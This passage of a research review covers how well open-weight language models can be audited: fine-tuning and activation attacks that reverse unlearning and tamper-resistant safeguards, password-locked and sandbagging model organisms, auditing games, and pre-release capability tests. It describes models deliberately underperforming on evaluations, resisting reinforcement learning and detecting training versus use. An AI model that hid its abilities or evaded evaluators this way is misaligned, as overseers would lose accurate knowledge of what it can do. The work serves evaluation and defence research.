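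The results were different for facts that the researchers had taught the model themselves. They fine-tuned the model on invented names and birth years, then applied unlearning. RMU still showed high recovery, but the other two methods stayed below 35%, which is close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining, so unlearning can reverse it. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts taught this way, so they probably make unlearning look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

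Because the birthdays were invented, the method could also be checked on a model that had never learned them. That model reached at most 31.2% after the same fine-tuning, so the training group contained very little information about the test group.

A high recovery rate is good evidence of hidden knowledge, but a low one doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some facts might not bring back the others. To probe this, Deeb and Roger trained a model to conceal certain people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the concealed birthdays fell to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%. The test also needs independent facts. A skill such as programming doesn't obviously divide into independent parts, because practising one part teaches something about the rest.

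### Recovery from a handful of examples

Relearning tests can also rule out fresh teaching by using too little data to contain the answers. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* on three versions of Zephyr 7B. One was trained with RMU, another with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes unwanted answers less likely, and the third had only ordinary safety training to refuse questions on the same subjects. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where the original model scored 64.4%. As in FAR.AI's tests, refusals could not lower the score.

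| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The retain-set row is the most informative. The ten retain-set examples came from material the model was supposed to keep, yet they raised the RMU model's score by almost 32 points, or about 400 of the 1,273 questions. Ten passages can't teach that many answers. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely.

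RMU hid the knowledge no more securely than refusal training did. Its scores before fine-tuning were similar and its recovery was greater.

Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's score, to 64.7%, by altering its activations as it ran, without changing its weights. This supports the same conclusion without any training. They derived the alteration by comparing the unlearned model with the original, so it did carry some information from the original, but a single direction per layer can hold little of what is needed to answer hundreds of biology questions.

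These results also weaken the earlier evidence from probes. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the RMU model's intermediate layers, accuracy was close to chance at every layer, although training on a few examples was enough to recover the knowledge. An auditor who can't find knowledge in a model's activations therefore can't conclude that it is gone from the weights.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

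Che and colleagues compared unlearning methods on a larger scale. They applied eight methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight versions of the model at different stages of each. They added one model released by other researchers, then attacked all 65 models in eleven ways. Five attacks only searched for prompts, and the other six tampered with the model's activations or weights.

To rank the methods, they used a score that rewards lost biology knowledge and penalises lost general ability:

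unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 1 means that the model guesses on biology and has lost no general ability. Circuit breaking scored highest. It lowered WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, which gives (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.96. The table shows the best version of six of the methods. TAR and RepNoise are designed to withstand fine-tuning.

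| Method | WMDP biology accuracy | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

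Against circuit breaking, the best prompt attack recovered two points of accuracy, while tampering recovered forty, so an auditor who used only prompts would have judged the method a near-complete success. The fine-tuning attacks that recovered the forty points used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

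Only the model trained with TAR resisted relearning, but it also lost general ability. Its conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and it often struggled to write fluently. Che and colleagues therefore consider its resistance unremarkable.

Models trained with RMU recovered only to 0.57 in Che and colleagues' tests but almost completely in Łucki and colleagues' tests, which used less data. The two teams used different base models and versions of RMU, so neither ranking of methods should be treated as settled.

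The study also tested whether fine-tuning attacks can help auditors estimate what untried prompt attacks might extract. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack whose details most of the team did not know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. An auditor could therefore use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract, though a prompt may occasionally extract more.

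Tampering results were less good at predicting exact scores. When Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the result of the worst prompt attack, including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The 65 models also provide far less evidence than 65 independent trials would, because all of them descend from one base model and 64 are snapshots from eight methods.

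### The dispute over durability

Researchers responded to such failures by training models to withstand fine-tuning. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise at every layer. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) first unlearns the material, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, calls it the first method robust to the attacks its developers considered.

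In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran evaluations of TAR and RepNoise on the developers' own released models. They report that TAR's developers claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps across 28 attacks. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

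Chance strongly affected the results of these attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random seed. In the original evaluation, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the model's biology score to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so TAR's developers had reported real results from an unrepresentative sample. The RepNoise evaluation had the same problem because its original test code fed in the training data in a fixed order and produced only one outcome.

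Other small changes had similar effects. Replacing the developers' training program with a widely used standard one made the attacks succeed more consistently. Without any fine-tuning, an early version of TAR scored near 25% on the biology questions in the usual format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues presented them as a chat and graded the full written answers. A later version fixed this weakness but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

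The failed attacks on TAR changed the weights enormously in the first few training steps, and Qi and colleagues suspect that this damaged the model's performance in general. A low biology score after such a run is not evidence that the model had lost its biology knowledge. When they fine-tuned TAR on its own retain set, which contains none of the material it was trained to forget, much of the biology performance returned.

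TAR also looked stronger because its developers reported the average score across the 28 attacks, while an attacker can choose the best one. If 27 attacks leave a model at 25% and one raises it to 65%, the average is 26.4%, but anyone who finds the successful attack has a model that scores 65%.

In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues put the best resistance confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, with most methods failing within dozens. They contrast this with developers' reports of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Part of the apparent gap comes from comparing steps with examples, since 10,000 examples is only about 156 steps at 64 examples per step. Some developers also report in steps. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, for instance, uses the phrase "hundreds of steps" in its published abstract.

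Researchers still disagree about how hard an evaluator must try to break a safeguard before calling it durable. RepNoise and TAR resisted the attack runs their developers reported, but failed when someone else repeated those runs or varied them slightly, as an attacker could. Qi and colleagues say that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases, and they recommend that developers state which attacks a claim covers.

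### Removal methods in 2026

The broadest recent outside test is *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, published in November 2026 by two researchers at Reflection. They used harmless topics, including capital cities, film directors and the programming language Perl, as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They looked for a method that would remove the target knowledge, leave related abilities intact and withstand attack. No method they tested did all three on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

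RMU again hid facts without removing them. After its deepest edits for geography, the model often failed to rank the true answer first as a completion. But when the researchers asked it whether each candidate was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes", the true answer came first every time. All 24 versions of this experiment also damaged other abilities too much.

The Perl experiments showed a conflict between removing a skill precisely and removing it durably. Editing one layer removed the skill cleanly in all five runs, but fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance in each. Editing every layer was hard to control. In one closely tracked run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. In other runs, performance in Bash, another language, declined before Perl performance had fallen to its target.

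Newer methods try to locate the knowledge before deleting it. Adversarial parameter decomposition, published in 2026, breaks a model's weights into components, and the Reflection researchers tried to delete the components responsible for single facts. Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or the model's performance on general text. Targeted parameter decomposition, also from 2026, lowered accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to harm other film knowledge. The researchers didn't run recovery attacks on either method, so the durability of the edits is unknown.

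Attacks that restored most comparable RMU models failed to restore models edited with PISCES, a 2025 method that edits internal features linked to a concept. The researchers class this result as inconclusive because several models they had edited at randomly chosen features also resisted, even though those edits had removed less to begin with. The resistance may therefore come from the way PISCES edits weights.

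Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, address a different weakness in earlier work. A model can resist relearning simply because it has become bad at learning anything. Their method, Update-Matched Unlearning, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forgotten answers, records how the weights change, and applies the same change to the defended model and an undefended one. It then trains the defended model to suppress the forgotten answers while matching the undefended one on everything else. Because both models have received the change, training doesn't penalise the ordinary learning that comes with it.

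According to the paper's abstract, the defence lowered relearning by an average of 30.4 percentage points when the attacker used forgotten material, and by 9.9 points under harmless fine-tuning. In the introduction, the first figure is 28.8 points, averaged over three underlying unlearning methods instead of four. Accuracy on newly taught tasks rose by 3.5 points. When the researchers left the undefended model unchanged, relearning stayed about as low, so the two versions would have scored about equally on a test of relearning alone. But the defended model then learned new tasks less well than before the defence.

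These are the developers' own results. One of the two benchmarks, TOFU, uses facts about fictional authors, which researchers teach the model by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found this kind of knowledge easier to remove, so the method's performance on TOFU is weak evidence of how well it removes virology knowledge learned in pretraining.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a standard model more robust by having a small model that learned safe behaviour during pretraining correct its answers token by token. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the rate at which attacks got harmful answers rose by 5.0 points in the corrected model and 11.6 points in a model with ordinary safety training. The researchers report that the approach also makes unlearning more robust. But their main experiment measures accidental loss of safety, and someone trying to recover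 a specific capability would choose more relevant data than school mathematics.

No unlearning method in these studies has both kept a model's general abilities and withstood determined fine-tuning by outside testers. TAR resisted most of the short attacks that Che and colleagues tried, but it damaged the model and failed under Qi and colleagues' longer attacks. The result for PISCES is unresolved. The evidence for Update-Matched Unlearning and the borrowed-safety method so far comes from their developers.

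### What relearning speed can show

Researchers often report how many steps or examples a model needs to regain a capability. Fast recovery is strong evidence of retained knowledge if the training data don't contain the answers, as in the experiments with retain-set text. If the data do contain them, speed alone is ambiguous. Deeb and Roger point out that speed has no natural baseline, because we can't tell from a step count how quickly a model that never knew the material would have learned it.

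A reference model can supply the baseline. If an unlearned model regains a 60% score after 50 steps and the reference model needs 2,000 steps to reach the same score, the unlearned model probably still had most of what it regained. If the reference model needs only 60 steps, the unlearned model could have learned nearly all of it from the training data.

Slow recovery is harder to interpret. The knowledge may be gone, but the attack may also have used poor settings or become unstable, as it did with TAR. The model may also have lost its general ability to learn, which an auditor can check by teaching it something new and harmless. In Reflection's PISCES experiment, edited models learned five of eight invented facts and the original learned six, so the edit had not stopped them from learning.

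Even the number format of the weights can affect the results. Training usually keeps weights in 32-bit format, but developers often release them in a less precise 16-bit format, and the rounding can erase small changes. In the gentlest of Reflection's Perl attacks, about 82% of the recovered performance disappeared when the researchers tested the model in 16 bits. With larger training steps, nearly all of it survived. An auditor who tested only the gentle attack in 16 bits would have overestimated the model's resistance, and an attacker could avoid the rounding effect by using slightly larger training steps.

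Relearning speed directly measures the cost of an attack, which is currently low. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to obtain suitable training data.

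## Tests on models with deliberately hidden capabilities

Suppose an auditor tries every available elicitation method on an open-weight model, and its score on a hazardous subject stays low. The model may lack the knowledge, or the methods may have failed to bring it out. Auditing more models doesn't settle the matter, because auditors can count the hidden capabilities they find but not the ones they miss. Two error rates describe how well a method works:

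miss rate = hidden capabilities the method failed to find / all hidden capabilities in the models tested

false-alarm rate = models wrongly flagged / all models with nothing hidden

Calculating either rate requires knowing in advance which models have a hidden capability. Researchers therefore build models, often called model organisms, with a known hidden capability and check whether auditing methods find it. Deeb and Roger did this on a small scale when they trained a model to conceal some people's birthdays.

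### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning does to an existing skill, using small models whose skills they knew exactly. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count how often the letters a, b or c occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a. Given a string with four a's and five b's, the model could count the a's as before, add one and correctly answer five. It would then seem to have lost the ability to count a's, even though it still used that ability every time. Jain and colleagues call a small adjustment on top of an old skill, such as adding one, a wrapper.

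Several tests supported this explanation. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's, and probes could still read the number of a's from its activations. Further training on the original task also restored the skill, within 100 to 1,000 steps if the model had seen plenty of b's in pretraining. If it had seen few, recovery took about 3,000 steps, closer to the 4,500 needed by a model that had learned to count only b's in pretraining. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate sometimes changed the underlying computation too, rather than only adding a wrapper.

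The team then fine-tuned small story-writing models to stop producing plot twists. The most effective of three procedures cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The team next trained the models, including the control, to write twists again. After 30 steps, two models fine-tuned with that procedure at different step sizes reached 56% and 44%, and the control reached 31%. After 300 steps, they were at 69% and 81%, and the control was at 44%. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories, so the individual differences are imprecise.

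### Password-locked models

A password-locked model performs well only when a particular string, the password, appears in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about seven billion parameters to give strong answers when the password was present and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password carries no information about the task, so a high score with it proves that the model has the ability. An auditor who doesn't know the password tries to reach the same score without it. The researchers compare a model that hides its abilities from evaluators to Volkswagen's cars, which hid their high emissions from testers.

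"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" studies models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The hidden abilities were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. For tasks that require long answers, fine-tuning without the password on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

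Elicitation fell short in several situations:

- On code explanations, fine-tuning never reached the score the model achieved with the password, probably because the model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.
- When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden level. More demonstrations didn't close the gap.
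- Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers, recovered most of the ability on code and code explanations. It did badly on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it almost never produced a correct solution for training to reward.

Fine-tuning also unlocked capabilities more broadly than the researchers expected. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and unlocking often spread between subjects even when each had its own password, though less evenly on MMLU. This would help an auditor who can't safely write demonstrations for the most dangerous questions. But demonstrations from subjects the lock had never covered weren't very effective.

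One objection is that fine-tuning created these locks, so it may also remove them unusually easily. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on tiny models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. All the models eventually unlocked, but those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data as those locked afterwards.

### Harder locks

For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities were harder to bring out, using circuit breaking to scramble the model's activations when the password is absent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning could bring out the hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it runs, failed on the circuit-broken models. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) also reports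 that fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective in *The Elicitation Game*, which tested prompts containing worked examples as well.

A later experiment on the same two types of model gave less clear-cut results. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on locked versions of two Mistral models, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. The table shows percentage accuracy after each method.

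| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first words of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
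| Training selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

On the password-locked base model, full fine-tuning recovered only half as much as five examples in the prompt, but on the circuit-broken base model it recovered more than twice as much. An auditor who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated the capabilities of one of the models. Fine-tuning results also varied widely on the password-locked base model, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs. Fine-tuning may have done poorly there partly because it used too few demonstrations, since the benchmarks in this study are multiple choice and Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples for that format.

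The last row shows the researchers' own method, which looks for attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) whose activity diverges from that of related heads when the model underperforms. It then trains small corrections to those heads only. It did best or nearly best among the methods that change a model's internals, and its results varied less from run to run.

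### The auditing games for sandbagging

These experiments measured whether a method can unlock a model that the researchers already knew was locked. A real auditor also has to avoid wrongly flagging models with no hidden capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, worked with FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic to test both abilities in a December 2025 study (Taylor et al.). The study examined sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of them locked, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

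The red team trained its two sandbagging models to imitate a real weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that their mistakes would look natural. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits to attract suspicion. The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which it could not train the models, and 80 more for a second phase, in which it could fine-tune them. In both phases, it could compare the models with an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B that it knew to be honest. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

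| Model | What the red team had done | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing hidden; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing hidden; sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Nothing hidden; Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

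In phase one, the blue team judged one of five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbagging models, Cedar, which it declared the only model fit for release. In phase two, it judged two models correctly, with one miss and two false alarms. The scoring rules required the team to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, which probably led it to overstate its suspicions.

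The team found nothing suspicious when reading Cedar's answers, although Cedar was hiding capabilities. Reading answers also raised false suspicions about honest models. An automated analysis flagged Baobab partly because its score of 49.9% looked too neat. The team suspected Yew because it repeated failed commands, although it was functionally identical to the trusted model they were comparing it with.

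Prompting was no better. The team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements, but Cedar improved less than two of the honest models did. Probes trained to detect deception gave consistently high readings on Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

Fine-tuning each model on a single correct demonstration of the task worked best. It brought Cedar up to its full hidden performance and revealed that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try the method on hacking challenges, but tests after the game showed that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so much of the gain from fine-tuning must have come from something other than removing the lock.

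That surplus also weakens the method as a detector. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions after one demonstration, and the trusted model gained 10 on a reasoning test. Nearly every model became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses, because the computer opponent always made the same replies and the demonstration contained a sequence of moves that worked.

These false alarms don't distort an elicited score, because a 10-point gain in an honest model is part of what that score measures. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging by training on the test task, rather than on proving that it occurred. When measuring retained capability, however, counting the same gain is an error, and correcting it requires a reference model more closely matched to the audited model than the blue team's was.

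Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests drove refusals almost to zero but didn't improve either sandbagging model's scores. Removing refusals, as in the FAR.AI toolkit, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will show everything it can do. Fine-tuning on one task did nothing for Oak's performance on another, though it worked well for Cedar. The broad unlocking that Greenblatt and colleagues saw may not happen when a model hides its abilities on only a narrow set of tasks.

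*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that adding random noise to the weights frequently raised the scores of sandbagging models, whereas ordinary models only got worse. This suggested a way to detect sandbagging without any demonstrations. In tests after the auditing game, the best noise level raised scores by an average of 9% on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they were not. That difference is too small to rely on for a single model, and the method requires many test runs.

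### Follow-up studies in 2026

Jang and colleagues tested whether a model can resist reinforcement learning by never producing the good answers that training would reward. They locked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, so that it hid its abilities on coding and biology tasks. Reinforcement learning unlocked the weakly locked coding model but not the strongly locked one. On biology questions with a search tool, the locked model's accuracy fell during training in the situations the lock covered, while the same training improved the original model. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations removed both locks. The biology score rose from 80% to 98% in 10 steps, and the strongly locked coding model recovered in about 100 steps. A model's failure to improve under reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

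Good demonstrations may not exist for the most advanced tasks. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues trained models to sandbag, then tried to restore their performance using only weaker models as teachers. They found that reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to fool the weak grader, but fine-tuning on the weak model's answers before reinforcement learning worked reliably. According to The Decoder's news report *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, the combination recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, and fine-tuning on just ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99%.

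The result held only when the model couldn't distinguish training from later use. When the model could tell them apart, recovery with the weakest teacher dropped from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. An auditor of an open-weight model controls the prompts in both settings and can make them look alike, but doesn't know which cues a lock might respond to.

Another test, borrowed from clinical psychology, is to check whether a score is worse than chance. On 100 four-option questions, guessing gives about 25 correct answers. Someone who knew nothing would be very unlikely to score only 10, so a score that low suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform, and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. The test would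 also miss a model like Cedar, because imitating a weaker model usually produces a score above chance.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that its account of how sandbagging works could help auditors expose hidden abilities, but could also help bad actors train sandbagging that resists exposure.

### From planted locks to real models

The results so far are too few to give a useful miss rate. If a method finds the hidden ability in all n locked models, the highest true miss rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

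1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In the final auditing game, training on a single demonstration unlocked the hidden capabilities of both sandbagging models. With only two models tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 78% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successes in a row, and the result would apply only to models whose capabilities were hidden in similar ways.

Planted locks may be easier to undo than natural ones. Most come from short, narrow fine-tuning, and the models locked from scratch took more data to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to be especially good at the hidden task, which may have made that ability easier to recover. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports that it was difficult to train sandbagging models that could withstand even weak attempts to unlock them. Its methods did work on models that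 sandbagged because of an instruction in the prompt, but only by damaging the models' ability to follow such instructions in general. That success is weak evidence that the methods would work on suppression trained into the weights.

Planted locks are harder in other respects. The red team in the auditing games tried to deceive investigators, and Jang and colleagues tried to defeat reinforcement learning, while ordinary safety training has neither aim. Refusals are easy to see, and the fine-tuning tests described earlier removed them with little data. Unlearning was also quick to reverse in most cases, so the common forms of safety training appear to be no stronger than the planted locks. However, this comparison covers only cases where the knowledge came back. Auditors would have recorded knowledge as absent if safety training had suppressed it so well that no current method could recover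 it.

Naturally occurring examples can't fully close this gap. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) collects hand-labelled transcripts of AI agents, some of which show sandbagging that nobody had asked for. METR, which evaluates AI models, built the dataset because it lacked reliable examples for checking its automated monitors. But reviewers can label only the cases they recognise, so such a dataset can't establish how many they missed.

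An auditor of a real model also has few correct answers to use as demonstrations. The methods that worked best used correct answers to the test task or a similar one. For hazardous biology, writing those answers requires experts and creates dangerous text, and the answers might teach the model the ability the auditor is trying to detect. Answers from a weaker model avoid some of these problems but may leave part of the ability hidden.

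With open weights, an auditor can partly check the audit's methods by locking a harmless skill behind a password in a copy of the audited model. A colleague who doesn't know the password then tries to recover the skill with the same methods and budget as in the real audit. If the colleague fails, a low score on the hazardous subject is little evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Success is less conclusive, because the developer's safety training may have suppressed the hazardous knowledge in a different way from the password lock.

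## Evaluations of released open-weight models

Most studies described so far used small models, harmless stand-ins for dangerous subjects, or abilities the researchers themselves had hidden. Developers and government institutes have also tested large models shortly before or after release. These evaluations have fewer controls, but they cover models that anyone can now download.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b

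*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before releasing the model in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Gemma and Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI considered this inadequate because a determined attacker would change the model first.

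OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. Such an attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The company also used its own most effective training methods, which few outsiders have.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model comply with unsafe requests and to improve its skills in biology and cybersecurity. Rewarding compliance brought refusals close to zero without lowering the model's general abilities. For biology, the model practised on specialist questions with a web browser, and for cybersecurity it practised on hacking puzzles in a terminal. OpenAI did not release the modified weights.

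The clearest result came from long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. A language model graded the answers against detailed rubrics. Human experts scored about 20%. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts.

OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The score doesn't measure how much of the ability the model retained, because a browser can supply facts that aren't in the weights and OpenAI had no reference model.

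The fine-tuned model was still below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although OpenAI had built training data for that task. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model didn't help either.

Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. The original model never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Fine-tuning raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the other methods OpenAI tried added more than four points. OpenAI also used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. Every model scored 0% on these unless it received hints. OpenAI attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

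### How gpt-oss compared with other models

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, one of its closed models. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 trained not to refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models were about level on average. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's summary that gpt-oss falls short of o3 is therefore well supported in cybersecurity but less so in biology.

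The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On the questions about creating a biological threat, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored within the margin of error of all three. It scored clearly higher than them on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, but so did gpt-oss before fine-tuning. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model averaged 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

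OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open models as it did gpt-oss, or give them all the same tools, and it acknowledges that it therefore underestimated their worst-case capabilities. This exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that the release added little to what other open models could do. But it doesn't show how dangerous those models could be.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance the frontier, which contributed to its decision to release the model. The researchers warned that their estimates were noisy and that they might have underestimated the model's ability. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try further pretraining on the biology text that OpenAI had removed or reduced.

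### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Beijing-based Moonshot AI made its model Kimi K3 available online on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before the weights were due and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a selection of cybersecurity tests.

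ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity in June. Leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

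These scores give credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3's overall score was a little under half that of the leading models. The most serious outcome is an attack that can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. Zero successes in 41 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%, by the formula used earlier for miss rates.

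The other test was The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the leading US models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

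UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. One success in ten attempts shows that the attack is possible, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Refusals do not explain the gap. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, and the institutes had turned off the safeguards on the US closed models to reduce refusals. The institutes report no fine-tuning of Kimi K3, so its scores are lower bounds on what someone with the weights could get from it.

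### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its trimmed training data

Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 24, 2026, after trying to make it worse at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security-related text and exercises in the training material, removed them, and kept general programming tasks.

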